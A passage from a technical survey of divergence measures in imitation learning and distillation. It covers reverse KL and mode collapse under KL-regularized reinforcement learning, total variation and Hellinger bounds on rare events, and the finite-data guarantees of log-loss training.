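With a class of a million policies, 10,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and a best student whose reverse KL is 0.1, the data term is 0.0017, so more data would hardly help. Without the unknown constant, the guarantee is about 1 if B is 10 and about 51 if B is 500. The moment bound alone implies that no student's reverse KL exceeds B, so the theorem adds something only if the best student's reverse KL over a whole trajectory is well below 1, which is hard to achieve for long answers.

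### How online training can keep the worse student

Standard online methods let the current student act, ask the teacher for its distribution in each situation the student reaches, and then choose the student that best fits these distributions. DAgger, an older imitation algorithm, works roughly this way, as does on-policy distillation of language models. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step task in which every such method can settle on the far worse of two students, whether it measures fit by forward KL, reverse KL, a mixture of them or a capped version.

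Their task can be pictured as a choice about a tool. On half of the jobs, a student may open the tool at the first step and then has to use it at the second. With the parameter of the construction set to 5, the teacher opens it 0.67% of the time and almost always uses it in one particular way. The policy class contains two students:

- The cautious student opens the tool as rarely as the teacher does, but almost always misuses it. It also differs very slightly from the teacher on the other jobs.
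- The eager student opens the tool almost every time, but uses it exactly as the teacher would.

The cautious student has a reverse KL of 0.07 and the eager student 2.5, but if the eager student acts first, it stays in place. It uses the tool in nearly every tool job it records. When the tool is used, the cautious student has a loss of 20 for misusing it, while the eager student has a loss of only 5 for opening it. On the other jobs the eager student matches the teacher perfectly, so it fits the data better overall. A job on which it leaves the tool closed would worsen its fit, but this happens only about once in 44,000 jobs.

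The fitting rule penalises the cautious student for mistakes in a situation that it would hardly ever reach. This failure requires a misspecified class, since a student that rarely opened the tool and also used it properly would fit at least as well on every trajectory. The argument also assumes that the learner always picks the exact best fit from the class, and a neural network that changes gradually may behave differently.

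The algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose makes two corrections. It multiplies each candidate's loss at a given point by

min( 1, probability that the candidate gets to this point / probability that the acting student gets there )

and it caps the candidate's total loss along a trajectory at 1. When the eager student has opened the tool, the ratio for the cautious student is 0.0067, so its misuse counts for at most 0.0067. The eager student's loss for opening the tool counts as 1. The ranking is now correct. Limiting the ratio to 1 matters because a situation that the acting student rarely reaches could otherwise get an enormous weight from a single observation.

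The algorithm starts with equal weights on all students. In each round it draws a student according to the current weights, lets it act, and compares every candidate's corrected loss with the acting student's. It then raises the weight of candidates that did better and lowers the weight of those that did worse. With the learning rate from the proof, the cautious student would have 100 times the eager one's weight after about 2,400 trajectories. At the end it returns the student with the largest weight. Because the algorithm needs a separate weight for every student, it is not practical for neural networks, and Liu and colleagues leave a usable version and experiments to future work.

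The cap also introduces the factor B into the guarantee. With losses capped at 1, a trajectory with a loss of 5 counts the same as one with a loss of 500, so the capped average can understate the true reverse KL. The moment bound limits this understatement to a factor of at most 2B.

### When the teacher's own trajectories suffice

With full feedback, the learner can get the same guarantee without letting a student act, even though reverse KL is an average over the student's trajectories. This is possible because a student can only get into situations the teacher rarely reaches by taking actions the teacher rarely takes. Those actions cause a loss in the situation where the student first departs from the teacher, which the teacher does visit. Until a student has built up about one unit of loss, its trajectories are similar enough to the teacher's that the average capped loss is the same under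 both, up to a constant factor.

The cap is essential for this argument. Another two-step construction by Liu and colleagues shows why, and it closely resembles the assistant's situation. On half of the tasks, the teacher asks for help 1% of the time. One student never asks and would not know what to do with the reply. On the other half, the teacher takes a certain risky step 0.014% of the time. A second student takes this step a hundred times as often and then does the wrong thing. With B = 100, the numbers are these:

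| Student | Reverse KL | Average loss on teacher trajectories | The same, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks for help | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.010 |
| Takes the risky step too often | 0.364 | 0.028 | 0.025 |

The uncapped loss selects the risky student, whose reverse KL is 72 times the other student's, because the teacher's trajectories include replies to requests for help, which the other student would never receive. The capped loss correctly selects the other student. With B = 32 in the same construction, however, it selects the risky student, whose reverse KL is then about ten times the other's. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a factor of order B.

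If the teacher reveals only the probability of each recorded action, offline learning still works under the ratio bound. The learner finds a student that is close in squared Hellinger distance, and the student's reverse KL is at most that distance times a factor of order B∞. The moment bound is not enough in this case. Two students may differ only in actions so rare that n recordings have at least an even chance of containing none of them, but choosing the wrong student can give a reverse KL of B/2 or more.

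Online learning with action feedback can require far more data. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers one action out of thousands. A student that tries a different action learns only that it was not the preferred one, whereas the teacher's trajectories usually show the preferred action. With B∞ = 10, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a large policy class, m is about 22,000, and the additional factor m / log(em) is about 2,000. This is a worst case, and a student that already has a fair idea of which tokens are plausible should need much less searching.

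Human demonstrations fit none of these four settings, because a person recording a demonstration does not report even the probability of each action they take.

### Does reverse KL cause collapse?

People commonly call reverse KL mode-seeking, and the label fits the driver with a single curve. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that the label applies only to models too restricted to match their target, and it does not always apply even to those. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL as the teacher's distribution becomes flat, and then makes the student more varied than the teacher. However, experiments with language models showed no such effect on average.

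The main argument of GX-Chen and colleagues concerns reinforcement learning, which often makes language models less varied. The usual objective is

J(Q) = average reward under Q − β KL(Q||P₀)

where P₀ is a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Define a target distribution G(x) = P₀(x) e^(R(x)/β) / Z, where R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of what follows:

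KL(Q||G) = average under Q of [ log Q(x) − log P₀(x) − R(x)/β ] + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives J(Q) = −β KL(Q||G) + β log Z. Since Z does not depend on Q, training to maximise J minimises the reverse KL to G, not to the reference model. If G is concentrated on one kind of answer, a model that reaches the optimum will be too.

The relative probability of two answers under this target is

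G(x) / G(y) = ( P₀(x) / P₀(y) ) × e^((R(x) − R(y))/β)

With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^100, or about 10^43. If two answers receive the same reward, this ratio stays as it was in the reference model for any β, so a correct but unusual answer remains less likely than a correct and common one.

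GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small problem with two good outcomes. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In training, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They also changed the rewards so that the target gives all good answers equal probability. They report that this restored variety in language and chemical models while the penalty remained reverse KL, which is good evidence that the target matters.

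It does not show that the direction of the penalty is unimportant. With a forward KL penalty, KL(P₀||Q), they derive a different target, βP₀(x) / (Λ − R(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model copies the human assistant, and a direct answer earns a reward of 1 and a request for help 0.9. The two formulas then give these rates of asking for help:

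| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.1 | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 2.8% |
| 0.001 | practically zero | 0.3% |

The habit fades under both penalties as β falls, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but much faster under reverse KL. Part of the difference is just scale, since a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.037 would also give 2.8%. Still, switching the penalty without adjusting β makes a large difference. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), accordingly says that the type of penalty helps shape the target.

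*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a reverse KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every action the reference model might take keeps a nonzero probability. This is correct but weak, because that probability could be as small as e^(−100). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues that maximising reward pushes the policy towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only resists this.

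*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disagrees for misspecified models, which cannot represent their target. It argues that the structure of reverse KL drives the collapse in these models, and that a forward KL objective aimed at all correct answers could avoid it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also blames the reliance on reverse KL for the loss of variety. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the best possible solution, which a flexible model could reach, while the argument about misspecification concerns models that cannot reach it.

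In pure imitation, the target is the demonstrator's distribution P. Reinforcement learning afterwards adds a reward that changes the target, so even a perfect imitator can lose one of the demonstrator's habits, such as asking for help.

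## Total variation, and what each divergence allows for a single event

Questions about an imitator are often narrow, such as how likely it is to invent a source. Total variation is the most direct measure for such questions, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. An event can be any set of trajectories, such as all answers that contain an invented source. If the total variation is 0.05, the imitator's probability of any event is within five percentage points of the human's.

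The event with the largest gap contains every trajectory that the imitator produces more often than the human does. For Imitator 1, this event is inventing a source, which the imitator does 5% of the time and the human 0%. For Imitator 2, which never asks for help, it is answering directly, which the imitator does 100% of the time and the human 70%.

Total variation also measures how well a judge can tell the human and the imitator apart. Suppose the judge sees one trajectory, which is equally likely to come from either. By an identity that Sason and Verdú give, the best possible judge identifies the source correctly with probability ½ + TV/2. For Imitator 1, this is 52.5% for a single answer and 82% for a day of twenty independent questions, where the total variation is 0.64.

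### The worst reward gap

An imitation learner never sees a reward, so a performance guarantee has to hold for any reward that someone might care about. The reward gap is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the imitator's. Rohatgi and colleagues state an equality, which they credit to Foster and colleagues, for tasks where each state records everything that came before it. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, then

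largest reward gap over all such rewards = TV between P and Q

To see why, let R(x) be the total reward of trajectory x. The reward gap, Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) R(x), is largest when R(x) is 1 for every trajectory more likely under the human and 0 for all others. The gap then equals the total variation.

This argument requires R to be an arbitrary function of the trajectory, but a reward normally depends only on the current state and action. If the state contains the whole history, the reward at the last step can depend on the whole trajectory. Text generation is such a case, because the state is the text so far.

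Without a recorded history, total variation is only an upper limit on the gap. If a supervisor scores each of Imitator 1's twenty answers separately, and the day's scores add up to at most 1, the largest possible gap is 0.05. A supervisor who scores the day as a whole could instead give 1 if it contains no invented source and 0 otherwise. The human would always get 1 and Imitator 1 would average 0.36, so the gap would equal the full total variation of 0.64.

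The equality also depends on the cap on total reward. If total reward can range from 0 to 1,000,000, a total variation of 0.01 allows a gap of 10,000.

### Why training rarely uses total variation

When the demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, total variation has to be estimated with a discriminator. Ke and colleagues show that the ideal discriminator for total variation has only two outputs, ½ where the demonstrator's probability is higher and −½ where the imitator's is higher. An action that the demonstrator takes slightly less often than the imitator therefore gets the same output as one the demonstrator never takes.

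Total variation is also nearly flat when the two distributions hardly overlap. In the obstacle example, with drivers near −1 and +1, an imitator with a narrow curve centred on the obstacle at 0 has a total variation of 0.999999. Moving the curve to 0.3, almost a third of the way to the drivers on the right, lowers this only to 0.9997, so a training algorithm gets very little information from it about which way to move the curve.

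Total variation is also harder to use for sequences because it has no chain rule. Ke and colleagues interpret DAgger, which trains on the situations the imitator reaches, as minimizing an upper bound instead. The bound is the horizon times the average one-step total variation in those situations. For Imitator 1's day of questions, the true value is 0.64, but the bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

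### Rare events

If the total variation is 0.01 and a human does something disastrous one time in a million, the imitator may do it slightly more than 1% of the time, about ten thousand times as often as the human.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. People keep most truly devastating events well below 1%, so the events with the smallest probabilities may be the worst ones. Here are the values when the imitator differs from the human only in the frequency of one event:

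| Measure | From 1% to 2% | From one in a billion to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.0031 | 0.0101 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0039 | 0.151 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0017 | 0.0100 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest ratio Q/P | 2 | 10 million |

Total variation is the only one of the five that has the same value for both changes. Reverse KL is 39 times larger for the second change than for the first, while forward KL and squared Hellinger distance are three to six times larger.

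This matters most when something pushes the system towards the event. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a model that maximises an imperfect reward while a constraint keeps it close to a trusted policy. They argue that a total variation constraint would behave much worse than reverse KL, even if the trusted policy were a perfect copy of the human. With a total variation limit of 0.01, the model gains most by moving 1% of its probability from the behaviour with the lowest reward to the behaviour with the highest. The constraint allows this even if a human would never behave that way.

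### How the four measures limit one another

Write h for the Hellinger distance, the square root of the squared Hellinger distance. Sason and Verdú collect the standard inequalities, which take this form with total variation between 0 and 1 and h² between 0 and 2:

- h²/2 ≤ TV ≤ h √(1 − h²/4)
- h² ≤ KL
- TV ≤ √(KL/2), known as Pinsker's inequality
- TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The inequalities with KL hold for both KL(P||Q) and KL(Q||P). Pinsker's inequality is the tighter of the last two when KL is small, but it is uninformative once KL reaches 2, because its bound is then at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1.

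A small KL in either direction therefore makes the other two measures small, but small values of those two don't guarantee a small KL. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL is arbitrarily large. For example, an imitator that never takes a precaution the human takes one time in a million, but otherwise keeps the human's proportions, has a total variation of one in a million and an infinite forward KL. Limiting the ratio of probabilities prevents this. If the human's probability for a trajectory is never more than W times the imitator's, forward KL is at most (2 + log W) h², an inequality that Rohatgi and colleagues use in a proof. With W = 1,000, 2 + log W is 8.9.

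### Reducing a divergence to one event

These inequalities give loose bounds on the probability of rare events. If the forward KL is 0.0001, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.0071, which would allow the imitator to take an action the human never takes up to 0.71% of the time. Applying the divergence directly to that event lowers the limit to 0.01%.

Recording only whether the event A happened in a trajectory discards information. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that KL cannot increase when both distributions go through the same processing, and the same is true of the other measures here. The divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is therefore at most the divergence between P and Q. Solving this inequality for Q(A) gives exact limits, since an imitator can reach them by changing only the frequency of A and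 keeping the human's proportions within A and outside it.

Distributions on two outcomes are also enough for comparing f-divergences with each other. *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) proves that these distributions determine which pairs of values any two f-divergences can take.

Suppose the human never does A, so P(A) = 0.

- Forward KL is at least log(1/(1 − Q(A))), so Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−forward KL).
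- For reverse KL, any finite value rules the event out.
- For squared Hellinger distance, the two outcomes add up to 2 − 2√(1 − Q(A)). Hence Q(A) ≤ h² − h⁴/4, which is slightly below h².
- For total variation, Q(A) ≤ TV.

If the human does A occasionally, the same two-outcome formulas can be solved numerically. This table gives the highest possible Q(A) when the measure at the top of the column equals 0.1:

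| Human probability of A | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared Hellinger | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0 | 9.8% | 10% |
| One in a billion | 9.5% | 0.7% | 9.8% | 10% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 1% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 16.5% | 11% |

For very rare events, forward KL, squared Hellinger distance and total variation give almost the same ceiling, and it hardly depends on how rare the event is. Only reverse KL rules out events that the human never causes. Its ceiling jumps between the first two rows, from zero for those events to one trajectory in 150 for an event that the human causes once in a billion trajectories.

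The reason is the logarithm. The two-outcome formula for reverse KL implies

Q(A) × ( log( Q(A)/P(A) ) − 1 ) ≤ reverse KL

In the one-in-a-million row, the imitator does A about 12,000 times as often as the human. The logarithm of 12,000 is 9.4, so the ceiling is roughly 0.1/(9.4 − 1), or 1.2%. Making the event a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to log(1/P(A)), so the ceiling falls by less than half.

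Reverse KL also loses most of its advantage when the requirement is strict. Suppose an event has probability one in a million under the expert, and the imitator must keep it below one in 100,000. A bound on reverse KL over the whole trajectory guarantees this only if the bound is at most 0.000014. The corresponding limits are 0.000009 for total variation, 0.0000067 for forward KL and 0.0000047 for squared Hellinger distance. The largest of the four limits is only about three times the smallest.

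Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a logarithmic bound of this kind for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator to act in its place. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Assuming that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models, they bound the imitator's reverse KL and deduce that events the demonstrator would almost never cause remain unlikely.

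However, the guarantee is numerically extremely weak. In the paper's toy example, the imitator has about half a million models and acts for 32,768 steps. If the models start with equal weights, the bound falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the human demonstrator is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19). The imitator did far better than the bound guarantees. It needed the demonstrator 487 times per run on average and never lost a simulated client in 20 runs. The theorem is useful mainly as a proof that such a guarantee can exist in a world that never resets.

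### The general Hellinger bound

Squared Hellinger distance has a convenient form for any event. The two-outcome version contains the term (√Q(A) − √P(A))², and the other term is never negative, so

√Q(A) ≤ √P(A) + h

Squaring both sides gives Q(A) ≤ P(A) + 2h√P(A) + h², which is at most 2P(A) + 2h². If the human never causes the event, P(A) = 0 and the first bound becomes Q(A) ≤ h². Bounding Q(A) by total variation instead gives a much weaker result, because total variation can be almost as large as h. With h² = 0.0001, the direct bound is 0.01%, while the bound from total variation is 1%.

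The bound is useful for an event when h² is no larger than the probability that the human causes the event. If both are one in a million, for example, the imitator causes the event with probability at most four in a million. How rare an event the bound can cover therefore depends on how quickly training reduces h².

### Guarantees in a chain

A developer may train an imitator on human data, then train it further with a penalty for moving away from the original imitator. Total variation and Hellinger distance obey the triangle inequality, so if the original imitator is within 0.01 of the human and the final model is within 0.01 of the original imitator, the final model is within 0.02 of the human.

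KL has no such property. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that a policy can be arbitrarily close in KL to an imitator that is itself arbitrarily close to the human, and still have an infinite reverse KL from the human. Imitator 1, for example, has a forward KL of only 0.051 from the human, but a model that copies it perfectly also invents sources 5% of the time. If further training produces a model with a reverse KL of 0.1 from Imitator 1, the rate can rise to 17%. The reverse KL in the second stage restrains only behavior that is rare in Imitator 1, and inventing sources is no longer rare.

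### Missing human behaviour

The two KL divergences switch roles when the human does something the imitator might leave out. If the forward KL is finite, the imitator must do it at least sometimes. With a reverse KL of 0.1, the imitator can leave out up to 9.5% of the human's behaviour entirely. The limits for squared Hellinger distance and total variation are still 9.8% and 10%, because both measures are symmetric.

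A ban on complete omission may still leave almost nothing of a habit. The next table shows how rarely the imitator may do something when each measure equals 0.1:

| Human probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared Hellinger | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.09% | 0.002% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00002% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human assistant asks for help 30% of the time, and under every measure an imitator at this distance still has to ask fairly often. Total variation gives the best protection here. For a precaution the human takes 1% of the time, only forward KL gives any protection, and the imitator may take it as rarely as once in six million trajectories. In general, the two-outcome formula for forward KL gives

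Q(A) ≥ P(A) × e^(−1 − KL/P(A))

The exponent depends on the KL divided by the habit's frequency, so forward KL protects a habit well only if the KL is small compared with that frequency. A habit with a frequency of 0.1% could fall to about 10^(−47), which in practice means never.

### Bounding the ratio instead

Suppose that no trajectory is more than c times as likely under the imitator as under the human. Adding up the trajectories in an event gives

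Q(A) ≤ c × P(A)

Liu and colleagues use this ratio bound for distillation, with c = e^(B∞). With c = 2, an event that has probability one in a million under the human has probability at most two in a million under the imitator, and an event the human never causes has probability zero. This ceiling is proportional to the human's probability, and none of the four divergences provides such a ceiling.

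*Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) shows that the largest ratio over all events equals the largest ratio over single outcomes, apart from outcomes with probability zero. Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order infinity. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) extends this to expected costs. For any cost that is never negative, the imitator's expected cost is at most c times the human's. This bound holds however bad the worst outcome is, whereas total variation limits the difference between expected costs, and only for costs with a known maximum.

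Sason and Verdú also describe a family of divergences between these two. For a factor γ of at least 1, E_γ is the largest value of Q(A) − γP(A) over all events A, so the imitator's probability of any event is at most γ times the human's plus E_γ. Setting γ = 1 gives total variation, and the ratio bound with c = γ holds when E_γ is zero.

A bound on the ratio Q/P does little to prevent missing behaviours. Imitator 2 never asks for help, yet its largest ratio is only 1/0.7 = 1.43. Preserving the human's behaviours requires a bound on P/Q instead. If P/Q never exceeds 2, the imitator does everything at least half as often as the human, no matter how rare the behaviour is.

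The main drawback of ratio bounds is that they are very hard to establish. Because ratios multiply along a trajectory, even a limit of 1.01 per token allows a factor of 145 over a 500-token answer. Keeping that factor to 2 requires a limit of about 1.0014 per token.

### Equal values are not equally easy to reach

The tables set each measure to 0.1, but that value is much harder to achieve for some measures than for others. A KL of 0.1 in either direction guarantees a squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.1, but an imitator with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.1 can have infinite KL in both directions. For a 500-token answer, a total KL of 0.1 averages only 0.0002 per token.

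Finite data cannot always guarantee a small forward KL, even in a realizable problem. Squared Hellinger distance avoids this problem, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that log-loss training reduces it at a fast rate that is not generally possible for total variation.

The zero in the reverse KL column is the hardest value to obtain. Language models normally give every token some probability, so a single text that a human has zero probability of writing makes the reverse KL infinite. When the demonstrator is another language model, reverse KL can be finite, but then the logarithmic ceiling applies instead of the zero.

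## Hellinger distance: what log-loss training guarantees from finite data

Training on log loss lowers forward KL, but the main theorem about what this training achieves with limited data bounds squared Hellinger distance. Forward KL can become infinite if the recordings omit a rare behaviour, and with more recordings this can still happen with even rarer behaviour. Squared Hellinger distance rises only in proportion to the probability of the behaviour the imitator has lost. If the imitator drops a precaution that the human takes in one trajectory out of a thousand, the distance is about 0.001.

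Bounds on forward KL exist under stronger assumptions. Foster and colleagues discuss a 2024 analysis by Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues, which requires every policy in the class to give actions some minimum probability. Its bound also grows in proportion to the horizon. Foster and colleagues expect any analysis that uses KL to have both limitations.

### The proof

Suppose the policy class contains |Π| policies, one of which is an exact copy of the demonstrator, and the learner has n independent trajectories. For any policy in the class, with distribution Q, consider the average of √(Q/P) under the demonstrator:

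Σ P(x) √( Q(x)/P(x) ) = Σ √( P(x) Q(x) ) = 1 − h²/2

The last step comes from expanding the square in the definition of h², the squared Hellinger distance. Because of the square root, the average falls further below 1 as the imitator moves away from the human. Without it, the average would be 1 for every imitator that avoids actions the human never takes, however different the two were otherwise.

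The rest of the proof takes four steps:

1. Multiply √(Q/P) over the n recordings. Because they are independent, the product has an average of (1 − h²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh²/2).
2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Setting k = |Π|/δ, the product exceeds (|Π|/δ) × e^(−nh²/2) with probability at most δ/|Π|.
3. The class has |Π| policies, so the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most δ.
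4. The demonstrator's own policy is in the class, so the policy that maximum likelihood chooses gives the recordings at least as high a probability, and its product is at least 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen imitator therefore satisfies 1 ≤ (|Π|/δ) × e^(−nh²/2), which rearranges to

h² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear because the proof treats each whole trajectory as one observation.

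Rohatgi and colleagues emphasise that the bound holds however small the imitators' probabilities are. An imitator that gives a recorded trajectory zero probability has infinite log loss, but in the proof its product becomes zero, which eliminates the imitator.

The proof also covers imperfect training. If the chosen imitator's average log loss per trajectory is within ε of the lowest in the class, the bound on h² rises by at most ε.

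*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies Markov's inequality and the union bound to the likelihood ratio without the square root. This shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, no policy in the class has an average log loss more than (log|Π| + log(2/δ))/n below that of the demonstrator's policy.

### What a million trajectories guarantee

Take log|Π| = 20, which corresponds to about 485 million policies, with δ = 0.01 and a million trajectories. Then

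h² ≤ 2 × (20 + 4.6) / 1,000,000 = 0.000049

If the human never causes an event, the imitator causes it with probability at most h², or 4.9 in 100,000 trajectories. Bounding the same probability through total variation gives √0.000049, or 0.7%, a bound about 140 times looser.

The same value of h² also guarantees that the imitator keeps the human's common habits. If the human takes a precaution in 1% of trajectories, the imitator takes it in at least 0.86%. The imitator might never take a precaution that the human takes in fewer than 4.9 out of 100,000 trajectories.

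Guaranteeing that the imitator does something the human would never do in at most one in a million trajectories, on average, would take 49 million training trajectories. Whatever the size of the dataset, if the imitator runs for as many trajectories as it was trained on, the bound allows an average of up to 49 that contain such an event. This is an excellent guarantee for a chatbot that occasionally phrases something oddly, but a poor one if a single such event could be a catastrophe.

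### Where the quadratic bound came from

Before this analysis, behaviour cloning had a reputation for doing badly on long tasks. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that its errors compound and derived a bound on the reward gap that grows with the square of the horizon.

Suppose an imitator takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step in the situations the demonstrator reaches. Its first mistake may put it in a situation that no recording shows, such as driving with two wheels off the road, and it may do everything wrong from then on. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, a mistake can lose the reward for that step and all later ones. Over H steps, the expected loss can reach about εH²/2. With 500 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is 12.5. If each mistake lost only the reward for its own step, the expected loss would be at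 most 0.05.

According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell also gave an example with three states in which the reward gap does grow this way. With n recordings, the guaranteed error rate per step is on the order of log(|Π|/δ)/n, which in general cannot be improved either. Multiplying the two results gives a reward gap on the order of H² log(|Π|/δ)/n.

However, the two worst cases cannot occur together if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation (is deterministic), the class contains it, and the imitator fits every recording. An error rate of ε per step might mean that a fraction ε of trajectories are wrong from beginning to end, or that a fraction Hε contain one mistake each. The loss is quadratic only in the second case. But an imitator with such scattered mistakes would contradict H times as many recordings, so training would rule it out with far less data.

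### Counting trajectories that contain a mistake

For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that

reward gap ≤ 4R × h²

where R is the largest possible total reward for a trajectory. Combined with the maximum-likelihood bound, this gives a reward gap of at most 8R log(|Π|/δ)/n. In the worked example, that is 0.0002 × R for trajectories of any length.

The proof uses a measure of disagreement between two policies. One policy acts, and the other also samples an action in every state the first one reaches. The disagreement is the probability that the two actions differ at least once during the trajectory.

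The demonstrator and the imitator earn the same reward until they first disagree, and after that the imitator can lose at most R. The reward gap is therefore at most R times the probability that they disagree.

The probability that the two policies disagree at some point is also the same whichever one acts, because they reach the same situations with the same probabilities as long as they choose the same actions. The older argument added a factor of H when it moved from situations the demonstrator reaches to situations the imitator reaches, and this symmetry avoids that factor.

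The last step is to bound the disagreement using the Hellinger distance. If the demonstrator is deterministic, then whenever the two disagree while the imitator is acting, the imitator takes an action the demonstrator would never take. The trajectories with a disagreement therefore form a never-human event, which has probability at most h² under the imitator. This argument also improves the constant in the theorem from 4 to 1.

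Because the theorem contains h² instead of h, halving its bound takes twice as much data rather than four times as much. A bound proportional to h also avoids the horizon, and it follows directly from the fact that the reward gap is at most R times total variation, which is at most R × h. In the worked example, that bound would be 0.7% of R.

If the class contains only deterministic policies, including the demonstrator's, counting mistakes gives a bound of the same order as log loss, because the selected policy makes no mistakes on the recordings. Foster and colleagues argue that log loss is more robust when training does not reach the minimum. An excess error rate of ε can reduce expected reward by up to RHε, while an excess log loss of ε reduces it by only about Rε. This comparison overstates the advantage of log loss, since the error rate is averaged over steps and log loss is summed over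 the whole trajectory. If every step has a small excess log loss, the sum also grows with the horizon. A clearer advantage is that log loss also works for stochastic demonstrators.

### Demonstrators who vary

A stochastic demonstrator may act differently each time in the same situation, so disagreement is not a useful measure. For example, an assistant who asks for help at random with 30% of questions would disagree with an exact copy of herself on 42% of them if both chose independently.

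The theorem for this case depends on how much the demonstrator's choices matter. At each step, compare the expected total reward just before the demonstrator chooses an action with the expected total reward just after. Let σ² be the average squared difference, summed over all steps. Foster and colleagues prove that, for R ≥ 1 and any ε between 0 and 1/e,

reward gap ≤ √(6σ² × h²) + C × R log(R/ε) × h² + ε

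where C is a constant. With log-loss training, the reward gap is of the order of

√( σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + R log(n) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

For a deterministic demonstrator σ² is zero, and only the fast term remains.

Suppose the assistant gets one question and earns 1 for a direct answer or 0.9 for a request for help. Then σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.0021, and the leading term is 0.0008, using h² from the worked example. If a request for help earned nothing, σ² would be 0.21 and the leading term would be 0.0079. Total variation alone gives only 0.0070, so the theorem helps only when the demonstrator's choices have a modest effect on the reward.

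Although σ² is a sum over steps, it never exceeds the variance of the total reward, which is at most R², so a long trajectory does not by itself make σ² large.

The proof tracks a running total of how much each action falls short of the expected reward. Under the demonstrator, this total has mean zero and variance σ². The Hellinger distance limits how much these values can change when the imitator acts instead. A direct version of this argument fails because the total could grow in proportion to H on some trajectories. Foster and colleagues show that such totals are very unlikely under the demonstrator, and stop adding to the total once it leaves a range of about R log(1/ε). The imitator's total could leave this range more often than the demonstrator's, but a small Hellinger distance also limits how often that happens.

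### Long answers and compounding errors

Text generation usually falls under the stochastic theorem, since people answer the same question in many ways. For any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct, Rohatgi and colleagues use the simpler bound h on the reward gap. In the worked example, this bound is 0.7 percentage points whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000.

This bears on a common criticism of language models, that errors build up as answers get longer. If every token had a fixed 0.1% chance of being wrong, only 61% of 500-token answers would be free of errors, and the share would be lower for longer answers. According to Foster and colleagues, researchers including Yann LeCun have speculated that this build-up is a fundamental limit of predicting one token at a time.

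The criticism assumes that the error rate per token stays the same as answers get longer, but the theorem limits the probability that the whole answer contains any error a human would never make. For a 500-token answer with h² at 0.000049, the chance that the first such error occurs at a given token averages at most one in ten million. If the policy class stays the same, this average must fall further for longer answers. Compounding errors in practice would then have to come from another source, such as poor optimisation or a model that cannot represent human text.

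### Why the bounds cannot be much better

Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds that apply to any learning method. For deterministic demonstrators, they use a task with two starting situations, one of which occurs once in 56n trajectories. The learner stays in its starting situation for all H steps and can earn 1 at each step. The two possible demonstrators act differently only in the rare situation.

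With n trajectories, the learner has less than a 2% chance of seeing the rare situation, so it has to guess which demonstrator it is imitating, and a wrong guess loses reward at every step. For at least one of the two demonstrators, the expected reward gap is at least H/(448n). Asking the demonstrator questions during training does not help, because the learner hardly ever reaches the situation it needs to ask about. The gap must therefore grow linearly with the horizon H when every step can earn a reward.

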